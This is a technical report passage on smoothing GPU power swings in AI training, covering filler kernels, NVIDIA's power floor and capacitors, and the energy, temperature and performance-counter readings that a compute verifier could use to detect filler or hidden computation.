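A job's start, checkpoints and finish are predictable from the training code, so the code can run filler at those moments without any sensor. Jensen and colleagues wrote such a program to compare with EasyRider, their battery-backed rack power supply. They call its filler a burn.

They first had to learn how much filler produces how much power. Their calibration program ran matrix multiplications for a fraction *d* of a short fixed window, let the GPU sleep for the rest, and read the average power through NVML. After repeating this for many values of *d* and several matrix sizes, they chose one size and fitted a straight line,

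*P*(*d*) ≈ *ad* + *b*.

To reach a target power *P*, the training code then sets *d* = (*P* − *b*)/*a*, limited to values between 0 and 1. For example, if a GPU drew 60 W at *d* = 0 and 240 W at *d* = 1, a target of 150 W would need *d* = 0.5.

This method controls only average power. The GPU still alternates between working and sleeping within each window, so if thousands of GPUs started their windows together, the burn would create a new oscillation at the window frequency. The operator of a large site would have to use very short windows or stagger them.

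The training code runs the burn at three points:

- **Warm-up.** Before the first training step, the target rises in a straight line from a low level to normal training power, over 30 seconds for example.
- **Checkpoints.** One GPU saves the model and its power drops. The other GPUs, which have to wait for it, burn enough to keep the total near its normal level.
- **Cool-down.** After the last step, the target falls gradually to near idle.

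The checkpoint rule asks a lot of a small machine. If *n* GPUs normally draw *P*ₜ each and the saving GPU draws only *P*ₛ, each of the others has to reach

*P*ₜ + (*P*ₜ − *P*ₛ)/(*n* − 1).

If two GPUs normally run at 70% of TDP and one drops to 30% while saving, the waiting GPU would need to run at 110% to keep their total power constant, which it could not sustain. With eight GPUs, the other seven would each need only about 76%.

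GPUs must also be able to wait without blocking their own filler. NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, makes GPUs wait by placing a barrier in their work queue, and a burn kernel behind that barrier cannot start. Jensen and colleagues therefore used a separate library, Gloo, for the checkpoint barriers. Gloo synchronizes the processes on the CPU, so the GPU can run the burn kernel while it waits.

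Their program does not fill the stall in each iteration. It ran on a server with two GPUs joined by a fast direct link, where only checkpoints caused visible dips. To fill these stalls on a large cluster, the training code would have to predict when the last compute kernel ends on each GPU, which is harder than knowing when a checkpoint is due. Choukse and colleagues suggest that filler software could use a model to predict upcoming phases and rely less on sensors, but they have not published a test of this.

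Faults are even harder to plan for. Jensen and colleagues scaled a power trace from H100 GPUs up to a 40 MW cluster and found that a computation fault cut power by 193.7 MW per second. Filler that runs only at planned times would not offset that drop.

#### The 19% energy saving

Jensen and colleagues then compared the burn with EasyRider by training a language model with 125 million parameters on a retired server with two Titan X GPUs, which are old consumer cards. EasyRider used 19% less energy than the burn and had a lower peak draw. They attribute the energy saving largely to the burn's warm-up, which delayed the start of training by about 41 seconds. EasyRider needs no warm-up because its battery supplies the difference while grid power rises.

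That explanation makes the 19% a poor guide to long training runs. Two 41-second ramps, one up from near zero and one back down, use about as much energy as 41 seconds at full power. That would be about 19% of the total for a job with three minutes of training, but less than 0.002% for a 30-day run. Even if a large site needed ten minutes for each ramp, the share would be tiny. In a long run, most of the waste would come from filling the stalls in every iteration, and this test had no stalls to fill. The people who ran it also designed EasyRider and wrote the rival program. A battery probably uses less energy than filler over a long run, since it returns most of what it absorbs, but this test doesn't show how much less.

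### NVIDIA's power floor

With the GB200, NVIDIA introduced smoothing inside the GPU. The chip's power controller reads hardware counters directly and can hold the power up without a filler process, so the operator doesn't need MPS, a monitoring thread or any change to the training code. Choukse and colleagues list four properties that an operator can program:

- **Ramp-up rate**, in watts per second, limits how fast the GPU's power may rise.
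- **Ramp-down rate** limits how fast it may fall.
- **Minimum power floor** is the least power the GPU may draw while a job is running.
- **Stop delay** is how long the GPU stays at the floor with no real work before it begins to ramp down.

A developer can set these from the machine itself, and a cloud provider can set them through the server's separate management channel without the customer's cooperation, which Firefly would require.

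The ramp rates apply a grid company's limit on power changes to each chip. If 83,000 GPUs together had to stay within 20 MW per minute, each could change its power by about 4 W per second, ignoring the rest of the equipment. At that rate, a GPU would take 200 seconds to go from 200 W to 1,000 W.

A good stop delay lasts longer than the pauses that occur in normal training. Suppose a network fault pauses a job for one minute longer than the delay. At 4 W per second, the GPU's power falls 240 W below the floor, and when training resumes, the job runs slowly for another minute while power climbs back. A very long delay avoids this, but the GPU burns power for longer after a job has ended.

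The floor also affects speed. If the grid company allows swings of 20% of TDP, an operator who sets the floor at 65% has to cap the GPU at 85%, which slows computation. A 90% floor would let the GPU compute at full power but burn more energy in every stall.

Choukse and colleagues tested the feature on a GB200 with a 65% floor, using an artificial workload with square power pulses that they note does not resemble real training. Their plot shows the ramp up, the steady period, the stop delay and the ramp down. They also calculated that a 90% floor would increase energy use by 10.5%, using Microsoft's power simulator and a recorded training trace. They do not report how much the floor slowed a real job.

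#### Why a 90% floor still leaves a 20% swing

Operators cannot set the GB200's power floor above 90% of TDP. The GPU can also exceed its TDP for around 50 milliseconds at a time, and operators cannot cap those peaks below 110%. Its power can therefore still swing by 20% of TDP. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a 100 MW job where the grid company allows swings of only 10 MW. The power floor alone could not meet that limit.

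The example is a little too pessimistic, because GPUs do not account for all of a site's power. Ardestani and colleagues put the GPUs' share of rack power at more than 70%. At 70%, the remaining swing would be 14 MW, which is still too much. The rack's power supplies normally absorb the peaks above TDP. If they did so completely, the swing would shrink to about 7 MW, and the feature would be enough for the site to comply.

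Where the power floor isn't enough, Choukse and colleagues suggest adding software like Firefly. With a floor at 90% of TDP, Firefly would only have to supply the last 10%.

### What the GB300 adds

The next product, the GB300 NVL72, is a rack with 72 GPUs. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a different mechanism for each part of a job.

When the job starts, the power controller caps every GPU's power and raises the cap gradually. While the job runs, capacitors in the rack's power supplies charge when the GPUs draw little power and discharge when they draw a lot. The capacitors take up about half the volume of each power supply and store 65 joules per GPU. When the GPUs' running average power falls to idle levels, a software driver switches on a burner in the hardware, which holds the power constant in case the job resumes. If the job resumes, the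 burner switches off at once. Otherwise, it lowers the power gradually. Operators can adjust the settings with NVIDIA's command-line tool for managing GPUs or through Redfish, a standard protocol for managing servers.

NVIDIA tested the new power supplies in a GB200 rack that was training a Megatron language model. With the old supplies, the rack's grid power rose and fell with the GPUs' power use. The new ones cut peak grid power by 30% and removed most of the fast variation. NVIDIA plans to offer the new supplies for GB200 racks as well.

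Capacitors waste far less energy than filler, but 65 joules of storage fills quickly. If a GPU's power dropped by 960 W, which is 80% of a GB200's maximum, and the capacitors absorbed the whole difference, they would be full after 68 milliseconds. Jensen and colleagues similarly say they can cover transients of up to about 60 milliseconds. They would last somewhat longer if they smoothed power towards the average instead of the peak, but a deep stall of 200 to 450 milliseconds would still exceed their capacity. Longer gaps need the burner, a power floor or a larger battery. EasyRider's battery has to store the equivalent of about eight seconds of full rack power to limit the rate of an 80% drop to 10% of rated power per second.

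With the capacitors, power measured at the GPU can still rise and fall while the power entering the rack stays level. NVIDIA designed the rack to tolerate these fast internal swings. A power floor or a filler kernel flattens power at both points.

### How long the power floor lasts

The GB200's smoothing feature wears out, so a built-in counter tracks how much of its life the operator has used. Choukse and colleagues write that this life depends on how often the feature runs and how much extra energy it burns. They call the expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, and say that real training will give a more accurate picture. They rate the feature's lifetime as medium, and the lifetimes of filler software and rack batteries as high.

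Oracle is much less positive about the smoothing features built into some newer NVIDIA racks. It gives them a life of "one to two years, depending on usage" and concludes that they are not a practical long-term solution. Oracle doesn't name the racks or explain where the figure comes from.

The two statements can both be true if the operators have different workloads in mind. If the counter measures extra energy and a GPU would otherwise draw 20% of TDP in a stall, then a 65% floor with stalls 20% of the time adds 9% of TDP on average. Under the same assumptions, a 90% floor with stalls 45% of the time adds 31.5%, or 3.5 times as much. A five-year life under the lighter use would shrink to about 17 months under the heavier use, which falls within Oracle's range.

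Each company also has a reason to favour its own position. NVIDIA employees co-wrote the more favourable paper, and Oracle was presenting its own software as an alternative. In a separate description of its data centres, Oracle lists hardware-accelerated GPU ramping among the methods it uses, so it seems to object only to relying on such hardware for years. Neither company publishes the counter's limit, which part wears out, or what the GPU does when the counter reaches it. An operator planning a five-year site should probably assume the shorter life until someone publishes data from heavily used racks.

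### Choosing among the designs

The choice depends mostly on who controls the training software and how tight the grid company's limit is. Meta runs both the site and the job, so it can put filler in the job's own environment. A cloud provider whose customers control their GPUs has a stronger reason to use the power floor. GPUs older than the GB200 lack the floor, so software is the main option apart from batteries.

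Choukse and colleagues recommend combining GPU-level smoothing for the ramps at the start and end of a job with rack-level storage for the swings in between. They rate storage as expensive, but Jensen and colleagues partly disagree. The parts for their 10 kW prototype cost about $3,500, and they calculate that storage at that price per watt would add less than 1.25% to the cost of a GB200 rack. That figure covers only parts, and an installed product would cost more to design and fit. Still, where limits are tight and a run lasts for months, storage avoids both the energy that filler wastes and the competition between filler and training.

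| Design | When it acts | Reported slowdown | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefly | GPU activity falls below a set level | Under 5% | Older GPUs, or on top of a power floor | Heavy CPU use; a filler crash can stop training |
| Oracle's probe | A tiny test kernel finishes quickly | "Minimal"; no figure | Older GPUs, with the customer's cooperation | Thresholds differ between machines; same crash risk |
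| Meta's always-on kernel | All the time, except on SMs where training competes | Under 3% | One company runs both the site and the job | Draws only about 800 W, so part of the swing may remain |
| Scheduled burns | Start, checkpoints and end of a job | No figure | Jobs whose ordinary stalls are already small | Misses faults and unplanned stalls |
| GB200 power floor | GPU power would fall below the floor | No figure | Cloud providers that cannot change customers' software | Leaves a swing of at least 20% of TDP; wears out |
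| GB300 capacitors and burner | Capacitors on every swing; burner when average power falls to idle | No figure | New racks with short stalls | Capacitors cover less than a tenth of a second of a deep stall |

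## What filler adds to energy totals and temperature

Filler adds to the site's energy total and warms the chips. A verifier can measure the energy total and the chip temperature, but cannot tell from either measurement that filler is the cause.

### The energy overhead

Suppose a GPU spends a share *d* of each iteration computing at power P_compute, and the rest stalled at power P_stall. Filler raises the draw during the stall to P_fill. Compared with the same job without filler, mean power rises by the fraction

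(1 − *d*)(P_fill − P_stall) / (*d* · P_compute + (1 − *d*) · P_stall).

For example, a GPU that draws 1,000 W while computing, 80% of the time, and 300 W while stalled would average 860 W. Filler that keeps the GPU at 800 W during stalls would raise the average to 960 W, an overhead of 11.6%. Across 50,000 GPUs, the extra 100 W per GPU adds up to 5 MW, which costs about $4.4 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Jensen and colleagues use in their cost estimate.

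The result depends heavily on the job. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* models stalls that take 20–45% of an iteration, and a pre-training job whose power falls by only 30% on average. Putting such values into the formula gives very different overheads:

| Share of time stalled | Draw while stalled | Filler holds | Mean without filler | Mean with filler | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
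| 20% | 300 W | 800 W | 860 W | 960 W | 11.6% |
| 20% | 300 W | 1,000 W | 860 W | 1,000 W | 16.3% |
| 45% | 300 W | 800 W | 685 W | 910 W | 32.8% |
| 20% | 700 W | 800 W | 940 W | 960 W | 2.1% |

The formula assumes that filler adds no power while the GPU computes. This may not hold for Meta's always-on kernel, which can keep running on any SM that training leaves free. The formula also gives only the increase in mean power, but a job that filler slows down draws that power for longer. With a 3% slowdown, the 11.6% overhead becomes 15% more energy for the same training run.

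No operator has published a measured energy overhead for a filler kernel. Ardestani and colleagues report the slowdown from Meta's kernel but not its energy overhead, and Oracle gives no energy figure. The nearest published estimate comes from a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, in which a power floor at 90% of TDP added 10.5% to the energy used in a recorded trace of a job on H100 racks. They did not simulate Firefly, but they judge that software and hardware smoothing have similar energy overheads.

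The 10.5% is close to the example's 11.6% partly by coincidence. If the GPUs in the recorded job computed at TDP and fell to 20–30% of TDP during stalls, the formula gives 10.5% when stalls take 13–16% of the time. The example has longer stalls, but its filler draws less power. With filler at 900 W, the example's overhead would be 14%.

### What a meter can conclude from the excess

A meter on the GPU in the example reads a mean of 960 W. A verifier cannot tell from this reading that the job would have drawn 860 W without filler, because a job with no filler that computed 94% of the time would also average 960 W. To calculate the excess, the verifier needs either the operator's figures for the stalls or a recording of the same job with the filler off.

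The excess is also smaller in percentage terms when measured further from the chip. If GPUs account for 70% of a rack's power, an 11.6% increase at the GPU is about 8% at the rack, so a meter error of a few percent matters a good deal. Ardestani and colleagues found that readings from Meta's rack power supplies were consistently too high. Meta corrects for this by using the 70th percentile of each minute's readings instead of the maximum. A correction fitted to fluctuating power may not suit a power trace with filler, in which the 70th percentile and the maximum are nearly equal.

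Energy per unit of training is not enough to show whether an operator runs filler, because ordinary settings change it by as much as filler does. Ardestani and colleagues found that when Meta lowered the power limit of a GB200 from 1,200 W to 1,000 W, power fell by 16.7% and performance by only 5%. Each unit of training therefore took about 12% less energy. An operator who made this change and added the filler from the example would use almost the same energy per unit of training as before.

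### Why one energy total fits many workloads

The power limit is one of several things that change how much computation can be done per joule. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ask how much undeclared computation this variation would let an operator run without the total energy looking wrong. They consider only total energy, whereas their earlier paper tried to tell training from inference by the shape of a power trace.

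They write a chip's power as

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀,

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy each one takes, and *P*₀ is the overhead that the chip draws regardless, such as leakage and idle power. A power meter shows only *P*. The same reading can come from a few expensive operations or many cheap ones.

Most of the energy of an operation goes into switching transistors. Arithmetic on longer numbers uses more circuitry, and each switch uses energy in proportion to the square of the supply voltage. Energy use also depends on how many bits change from one operation to the next. Repeatedly multiplying by zero leaves most of the input bits unchanged, while alternating between opposite bit patterns flips all of them.

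Kimpson and colleagues measured these effects on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU older than the H100. They ran matrix multiplications in 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory use. They knew exactly how many operations each multiplication took, so they could calculate the energy per operation from the GPU's energy reading.

| What varied | Highest energy per operation, relative to lowest |
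|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit floating point to 8-bit integer | 13.5 times |
| Data values | 1.88 times |
| Whether the data stayed in on-chip cache or came from main memory | 1.04 times |
| Supply voltage | about 1.5 times (assumed) |

The most efficient combination used 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation and the least efficient used 19.5, a 25-fold range. Memory use made little difference because a large matrix multiplication reuses its data many times. It would probably matter much more in a program limited by memory speed. The voltage figure is an estimate from general chip physics because the researchers could not set the GPU's clock on their computing platform.

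A filler kernel's power draw is a poor guide to how many operations it performs. A kernel that holds a GPU at 800 W could be doing very different amounts of arithmetic, depending on the numbers it multiplies and their format.

### How much computation an energy total could hide

Kimpson and colleagues measure the problem with β, which is the largest amount of undeclared computation consistent with the energy total, divided by the number of operations the machine could do in the same period in the declared number format. If β is 0.1, the operator could have used up to a tenth of the machine's capacity for undeclared work.

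They assume that the meter is perfect, that the operator really ran the declared work, and that the verifier has confirmed its number format. The verifier raises an alarm only if the total is higher than the declared work could explain. An operator can then do the declared work cheaply and spend the difference on something else. Two limits apply to the hidden work, one from energy and one from the time left on the machine:

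β(*h*) = min[ *h*(*r*₂ − *r*₁)/*r*ₕ + Δ*P*₀/(*r*ₕ*F*ₘ), (1 − *h*)γ ].

Here *h* is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The declared work uses between *r*₁ and *r*₂ of energy per operation, and *r*ₕ is the least energy a hidden operation can use. Δ*P*₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead power, *F*ₘ is the chip's peak rate in the declared format, and γ is how much faster the hidden work's format runs than the declared one.

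The A100 experiments supplied the energy values for declared work in a 16-bit format and hidden work in 8-bit integers:

- **Declared work** cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending mainly on the data.
- **Hidden work** cost at least 0.51 picojoules per operation. To find this, the researchers added increasing amounts of it to a fixed ten-second run and measured how fast the energy rose.
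- **Overhead power** was uncertain by 41.2 W. An idle card drew 62.9 W when cold and 96.2 W just after heavy use, and the researchers widened that range by 5% at each end for meter error.

According to NVIDIA, the A100 performs up to 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format and twice as many in 8-bit integers. With these values, the energy limit is about 2.14*h* + 0.26 and the time limit is 2(1 − *h*). The two limits are equal at *h* = 0.42, where β reaches its worst-case value of 1.16. This value exceeds 1 because the hidden operations run twice as fast as the declared ones.

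Perhaps no real program can reach this worst case, which combines the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work. The researchers therefore also built an example by comparing two runs that did the same declared work and used nearly the same energy. One of the runs saved energy on the declared work and used it for hidden operations. The largest hidden load that passed the energy test was 0.41 of the machine's capacity, though it passed narrowly and the declared work took up only about a fifth of the machine. The true worst case for this GPU should lie between 0.41 and 1.16, so a power meter alone is a weak check on the amount of computation.

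A verifier who knows more can do better. The restrictions below are cumulative:

| Added knowledge or assumption | β |
|---|---|
| The declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it on the verifier's own hardware | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as measured language-model layers | 0.071 |
| The GPU stayed warm and loaded throughout | 0.059 |

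β falls to 0.34 only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the operator ran the chip, because voltage changes with clock speed. Otherwise β stays near 1. Kimpson and colleagues write that no method of observing the clock is ready for use. They also assume that the two sets of hardware differ by only 0.05 picojoules per operation. With a difference of 0.2 picojoules, β would be about 0.54.

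The reduction to 0.071 depends on an assumption about what a cheater would plausibly run. The 0.51-picojoule operations multiply zeros, so they do no useful work. The researchers measured at least 2.53 picojoules per operation when they ran 8-bit layers from Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on real text. That figure is a reasonable guide to the energy used by useful work, but it comes from two configurations of one model. Assuming instead that the hidden work uses a 16-bit format because it is a serious training run lowers the initial 1.16 only to 0.66.

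These values describe one GPU model, and the energy readings came from the chip's own counter. An external meter would also record power supply losses and the energy used for cooling, both of which would increase β. There is no corresponding formula for a whole site, so a verifier cannot estimate a site's figure by multiplying 0.059 by the number of GPUs.

### Energy attributed to filler

Kimpson and colleagues do not consider filler. An operator allowed to run it has another legitimate explanation for a high energy total. If a verifier accepts an unchecked claim that a mean power of *A* went to filler, the formula for β implies that the energy limit rises by roughly *A*/(*r*ₕ*F*ₘ).

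The A100 in these experiments has a TDP of 400 W. Suppose the operator attributes 10% of that, or 40 W of mean power, to filler. Under the tightest restrictions, *r*ₕ*F*ₘ is 789 W, so the allowance adds about 0.05 to β, raising it from 0.059 to 0.11. An allowance similar to a normal filler overhead would thus nearly double what the operator could hide. This is an extrapolation from the published formula and assumes the worst case, in which none of the claimed filler ran.

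In the example of 50,000 GPUs, the 5 MW attributed to filler could run 5,000 of those GPUs at full computing power. Doing useful work with that power during the stalls would be difficult, for the same reasons Firefly's designers rejected useful filler. But a site meter adds up the power of every chip, so undeclared work could run outside the stalls, or even on other GPUs.

No published case shows an operator doing this, but an energy account can balance and still be wrong if its filler entry is just whatever energy was left over. The verifier needs to check that entry separately, for example by measuring the filler's power on a reference machine.

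### How filler should change temperature

A chip takes time to warm up or cool down after its power changes. The simplest model treats it as one object that stores heat and loses it to a coolant:

*C* d*T*/d*t* = *P* − (*T* − *T*₀)/*R*.

*T* is the chip's temperature and *T*₀ is the coolant's. *C* is the heat needed to warm the chip by one degree, and *R* is the chip's steady temperature rise per watt. After a change in power, the temperature moves 63% of the way to its new level in one time constant, *RC*.

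*Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) reports a test that loaded an Apple M5 laptop chip for seven minutes at a time, in which the simple model fitted the temperature to within 1 °C. The time constant was 20 seconds for one program and 45 seconds for another, probably because the fans sped up only partway through the second run. A liquid-cooled data-centre GPU will have different values, but if its time constant is close to 20 seconds, its temperature will barely change during a one-second power cycle.

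Suppose a steady 1,000 W keeps a GPU 40 °C above its coolant. In the earlier example, filler raises mean power from 860 W to 960 W, so the GPU's mean temperature above the coolant goes from 34.4 °C to 38.4 °C. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) presents a fitted GPU model in which higher utilization likewise raises power, and higher power raises the steady temperature.

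Filler cuts the power swing in each iteration from 700 W to 200 W, a 71% reduction, and should shrink the temperature swing in the same proportion. With a 20-second thermal time constant and one-second iterations, the temperature swing would fall from about 0.2 °C to 0.06 °C, and both are too small for a sensor that reports whole degrees to detect. The chip has time to cool during longer gaps such as checkpoints, so the effect of filling them should be easier to see.

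Filler also raises the peak temperature if the cycles are fast, because the temperature then stays close to its mean, which filler raises. If each phase lasts for minutes, the peak depends on the computing phase and filler hardly changes it.

A thermal model with one time constant is too simple for a large GPU. *HeatCache* (2026), which describes a scheduler for liquid-cooled servers, models heat as passing from the silicon to the chip's package, then to the coolant and the radiator, each of which stores heat. The silicon has little mass, so its temperature changes quickly, while the coolant's changes slowly. A sensor at a hot spot on the chip can therefore record temperature cycles that a coolant sensor does not.

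### What the temperature measurements show

No published measurement isolates the effect of filler kernels on temperature. That would require recording the temperature of the same GPUs running the same job with and without filler. Two sets of measurements come close, one of temperature cycles and one of peak temperatures.

*Balance of power* (Gan and Ranganathan, 2025) describes a change to the compiler for TPUs, Google's own chips for training models. The compiler identifies signs of an approaching power swing, such as synchronization points, and balances the activity of the chip's main computing units around them. In a test on realistic workloads, this cut the power swings by nearly 50%. The temperature swing at one chip's hot spot fell from about 20 °C to about 10 °C.

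Both swings roughly halved, as the simple model predicts. The original swing also shows that a hot spot's temperature can change by far more than the 0.2 °C calculated above. Google's power swings repeat as often as every few seconds and occur when jobs start and stop, so the chip has more time to cool.

However, the method differs from filler in that it may balance activity by spreading out useful work. Gan and Ranganathan report only small increases in average power and an effect of less than 1% on performance. The test therefore supports the prediction of smaller temperature cycles but provides little evidence of how much filler would raise a chip's average temperature.

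Google wants smaller temperature cycles to make its hardware more reliable. Repeated heating and cooling can warp components, alter the material that carries heat away from the chip, and contribute to electromigration, the gradual movement of metal in the chip's wiring. Filler might reduce this damage but add to the damage caused by a higher average temperature. Nobody has published a comparison of the two effects.

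The second set of measurements covers the overlap of computation with communication, which, like filler, puts computation into time the GPU would otherwise spend waiting. In *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training*, Go, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained several language models on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and found that overlap consistently raised peak temperature. In some jobs that split the model into many successive stages, the chips overheated and lowered their clock speeds, and training gained little or even slowed.

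Filler could have the same effect. If so, part of its reported slowdown would come from heat rather than direct competition with training. The comparison is imperfect because overlapped work also loads memory, while a kernel like Meta's keeps its data in registers.

#### Why a single temperature reading is not enough

The 4 °C increase in the example is small compared with ordinary differences between GPUs. In the air-cooled servers that Go and colleagues tested, fans blew air from front to back, and GPUs at the rear ran up to 27% hotter than those at the front. In *Lit Silicon*, Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025) gave eight AMD MI300X GPUs in one server identical training work. Among the four GPUs whose readings they plotted, the hottest ran 15.5% hotter than the coolest. A verifier looking for filler would therefore have to compare each GPU with its own earlier readings under the same cooling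 conditions.

Filler may also change the temperature differences between GPUs. Kurzynski and colleagues found that hotter GPUs generally ran at lower clock speeds, while cooler ones finished early and waited for them. The cooler GPUs would therefore run the most filler and warm up the most. In a server with front-to-back airflow, many of the cooler GPUs would be at the front, so their extra heat would reach the GPUs behind them, which are already the hottest and slowest.

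#### Memory temperature as a possible clue

Comparing the GPU's temperature with that of its memory might reveal more than either alone. *A Physics-Aware Framework for Short-Term GPU Power Forecasting of AI Data Centers* (2026) models the two as separate objects that exchange heat. For the GPU itself, the equation is

*C*₁ d*T*₁/d*t* = α*P* − (*T*₁ − *T*₀)/*R*₁ − (*T*₁ − *T*₂)/*R*₁₂,

where *T*₁ is the GPU's temperature, *T*₂ the memory's and *T*₀ the surroundings', and α is the share of the power that heats the GPU directly. *R*₁ and *R*₁₂ are the resistances to heat flow from the GPU to the surroundings and to the memory.

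A filler kernel that never uses HBM should have a higher α than training, which moves data constantly. At the same total power, a GPU running this filler should therefore be slightly hotter than one running training, and its memory slightly cooler. Decode should have the opposite effect because it relies heavily on memory. The model predicts these differences, but nobody has tested them on filler, and they would be smaller if the kernel used HBM.

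Mean temperature might also help distinguish training with filler from inference. Go and colleagues found that inference ran cooler on average than training, although its peaks remained high. Filler raises training's average further, which widens the gap with typical inference. A busy inference system could still run hot, and the gap would depend on the model and the number of requests.

Temperature can also serve as a check on power readings. *HeatCache* calibrates a GPU by running it at a series of constant power levels and recording how its temperature responds, then fits a model that can predict temperature from power. If a verifier calibrated a GPU this way and its temperature later differed from what its reported power predicted, one of the two readings would be wrong. A match would support the energy figure but wouldn't show how the energy was used, because a watt heats the chip equally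 whether it goes to filler, declared training or something undeclared.

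## What performance counters record while filler runs

An energy meter measures a GPU's total energy use, but performance counters record activity separately for the tensor cores, HBM and the links to other chips. Meta's filler uses only the tensor cores, while training and inference also move a lot of data, so in principle it should be possible to distinguish them using the counters. This may be harder in practice because a stall lasts a fraction of a second and many counters report averages over longer periods.

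### Coarse utilization

NVML's two utilization figures are the easiest readings to get. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines GPU utilization as the percentage of the sampling period in which at least one kernel was running, and memory utilization as the percentage in which the GPU was reading or writing its main memory. The sampling period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product, and both figures cover the whole GPU. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) report in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that polling NVML once a second did not measurably slow the workload.

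GPU utilization is nearly useless for finding filler, because one small kernel on one SM raises it as much as matrix multiplications that fill the chip. Even without filler, the communication library's own kernel usually occupies the GPU during an exchange, so utilization probably stays near 100% while power drops sharply. Oracle also finds it hard to tell from NVML whether training or its own filler is keeping a GPU busy. Memory utilization is slightly better, since filler that stays in registers doesn't raise it, but slow but continuous reads raise it as much as heavy traffic does.

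### Counters for separate parts of the chip

Three NVIDIA tools can separately measure tensor-core activity, HBM traffic and traffic over NVLink, the fast links that join GPUs within a server or rack. Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) monitors large numbers of servers, GPM is a newer set of functions within NVML, and Nsight Systems helps developers study a program's timing. A fourth tool, Nsight Compute, examines individual kernels in far more detail.

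| Source of readings | Time between readings | Overhead | Can it separate processes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVML utilization | 1/6 to 1 second | Not measurable at one reading per second | No |
| DCGM | 1 second by default, 100 ms at best | "Low"; no figure | No, only fixed partitions of the GPU |
| NVML GPM | More than 100 ms | No figure | No, only fixed partitions of the GPU |
| Nsight Systems, counter sampling | 0.1 ms by default, 0.005 ms at best | "Low"; no figure | Samples the whole GPU; a separate trace can list kernels by process |
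| Nsight Compute | One set of readings per kernel | Often very high, because kernels run several times | Yes, it profiles the kernels of a chosen program |

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) creates the partitions by dividing one GPU into as many as seven parts. Like the fixed partitions in MPS, they work poorly for filler, so DCGM and GPM will normally report the combined activity of training and filler.

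NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the documentation page for DCGM's counters, defines tensor activity as the fraction of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were active. Memory activity is the fraction in which data moved to or from the GPU's main memory, and it peaks at about 0.8 in practice. Each reading is an average over time and across the chip. A tensor reading of 0.2 could mean that a fifth of the SMs kept their tensor cores fully active for the whole period, or that all of them did so for a fifth of it.

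DCGM can also report false zeros. A GPU can collect only certain groups of counters together, so DCGM alternates between incompatible groups, and at high sampling rates some readings come back as zero. If the memory counter falsely read zero while the tensor counter read high, the result would look exactly like register-only filler. On the example GPU NVIDIA describes, the tensor, memory and NVLink counters can run at the same time, so a verifier who requested only those would avoid the problem.

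#### Averages, totals and clock speed

GPM requires a Hopper GPU (the H100's generation) or newer. The software calculates activity between two samples, which NVIDIA's *GPM Functions* advises taking more than 100 milliseconds apart. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) used GPM to monitor 208 H100s at RWTH Aachen University. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, they note that the hardware counts continuously, so the result includes short bursts of activity between samples. They saw no interference with DCGM or the Nsight tools.

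Wassermann and colleagues mainly warn that changes in clock speed can distort GPM's measure of SM activity, which is a share of clock cycles. An idle GPU may slow its clock, so a second of idle time can contain fewer cycles than a second of busy time. If a GPU spent half a second busy at 1,900 MHz and half a second idle at 345 MHz, its raw SM utilization would be 85%, not 50%. On a set of scientific programs, the raw figures differed from Nsight Compute's by 28 percentage points on average, and their correction for clock speed cut the difference to 2.3 points. Tensor utilization seems to have the same flaw. The error should be largest in long gaps such as checkpoints, where the clock has time to drop. Filling those gaps would keep the clock up and make the raw figures more accurate.

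GPM can also report running totals. NVIDIA's *GPM Enums* lists totals since the last reboot for active tensor cycles and for bytes sent over each NVLink. A verifier who read these totals once a day would learn nothing about individual stalls, but could compare the day's tensor cycles with the number the declared training should have needed.

That comparison could be more sensitive to filler than an energy total. Suppose matrix multiplications fill 60% of the forward and backward passes, as in *Chopper*. Suppose also that the tensor cores are active in 90% of cycles during those multiplications, and that the passes take 80% of each iteration. Mean tensor activity is then 0.43. Filler that kept tensor activity at 0.9 for the remaining 20% of the iteration would raise the mean by 42%, to 0.61. In the earlier energy example, which had the same 80–20 split, filler raised mean power by only 11.6%.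 The calculation assumes a constant clock and no filler during the passes. The verifier would need a good estimate of the job's legitimate tensor cycles, which requires either a reference recording or trustworthy records of the model and its training data.

#### Reading inside a stall

At DCGM's fastest rate, a 200-millisecond stall always contains at least one complete reading, and a 450-millisecond stall contains at least three. At the default rate of one per second, each reading covers a whole iteration of a typical job and mixes the stall with the computation around it. If memory activity were 0.4 during computation and 0.03 in the filled stall, a one-second reading would be 0.33. That reading and a tensor activity of 0.61 would look like ordinary training with large matrix multiplications.

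Nsight Systems samples counters much faster. NVIDIA's *User Guide* for the tool gives a default of 10,000 samples per second and a maximum of 200,000, so even the default would yield 2,000 samples within a 200-millisecond stall. But Nsight Systems is a developer's tool, and recording tens of thousands of GPUs with it would produce a great deal of data. A verifier would more plausibly use it on a few GPUs for a few minutes.

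### Expected readings in four states

No published recording shows these counters while a production filler runs, so the table below is inferred from how each kind of work uses the chip rather than measured.

| State (expected readings, inferred) | Tensor cores | HBM traffic | Chip-to-chip traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | High, with gaps between matrix multiplications | Moderate and uneven | Varies; heavy where exchanges overlap with computation |
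| Stall filled by register-only filler | High and steady | Only what the exchange itself needs | Heavy during the exchange; close to none while waiting for a slow GPU |
| Prefill | High, much like training compute | Moderate | Moderate if several GPUs share the model |
| Decode | Low | High | Small, frequent exchanges if several GPUs share the model |

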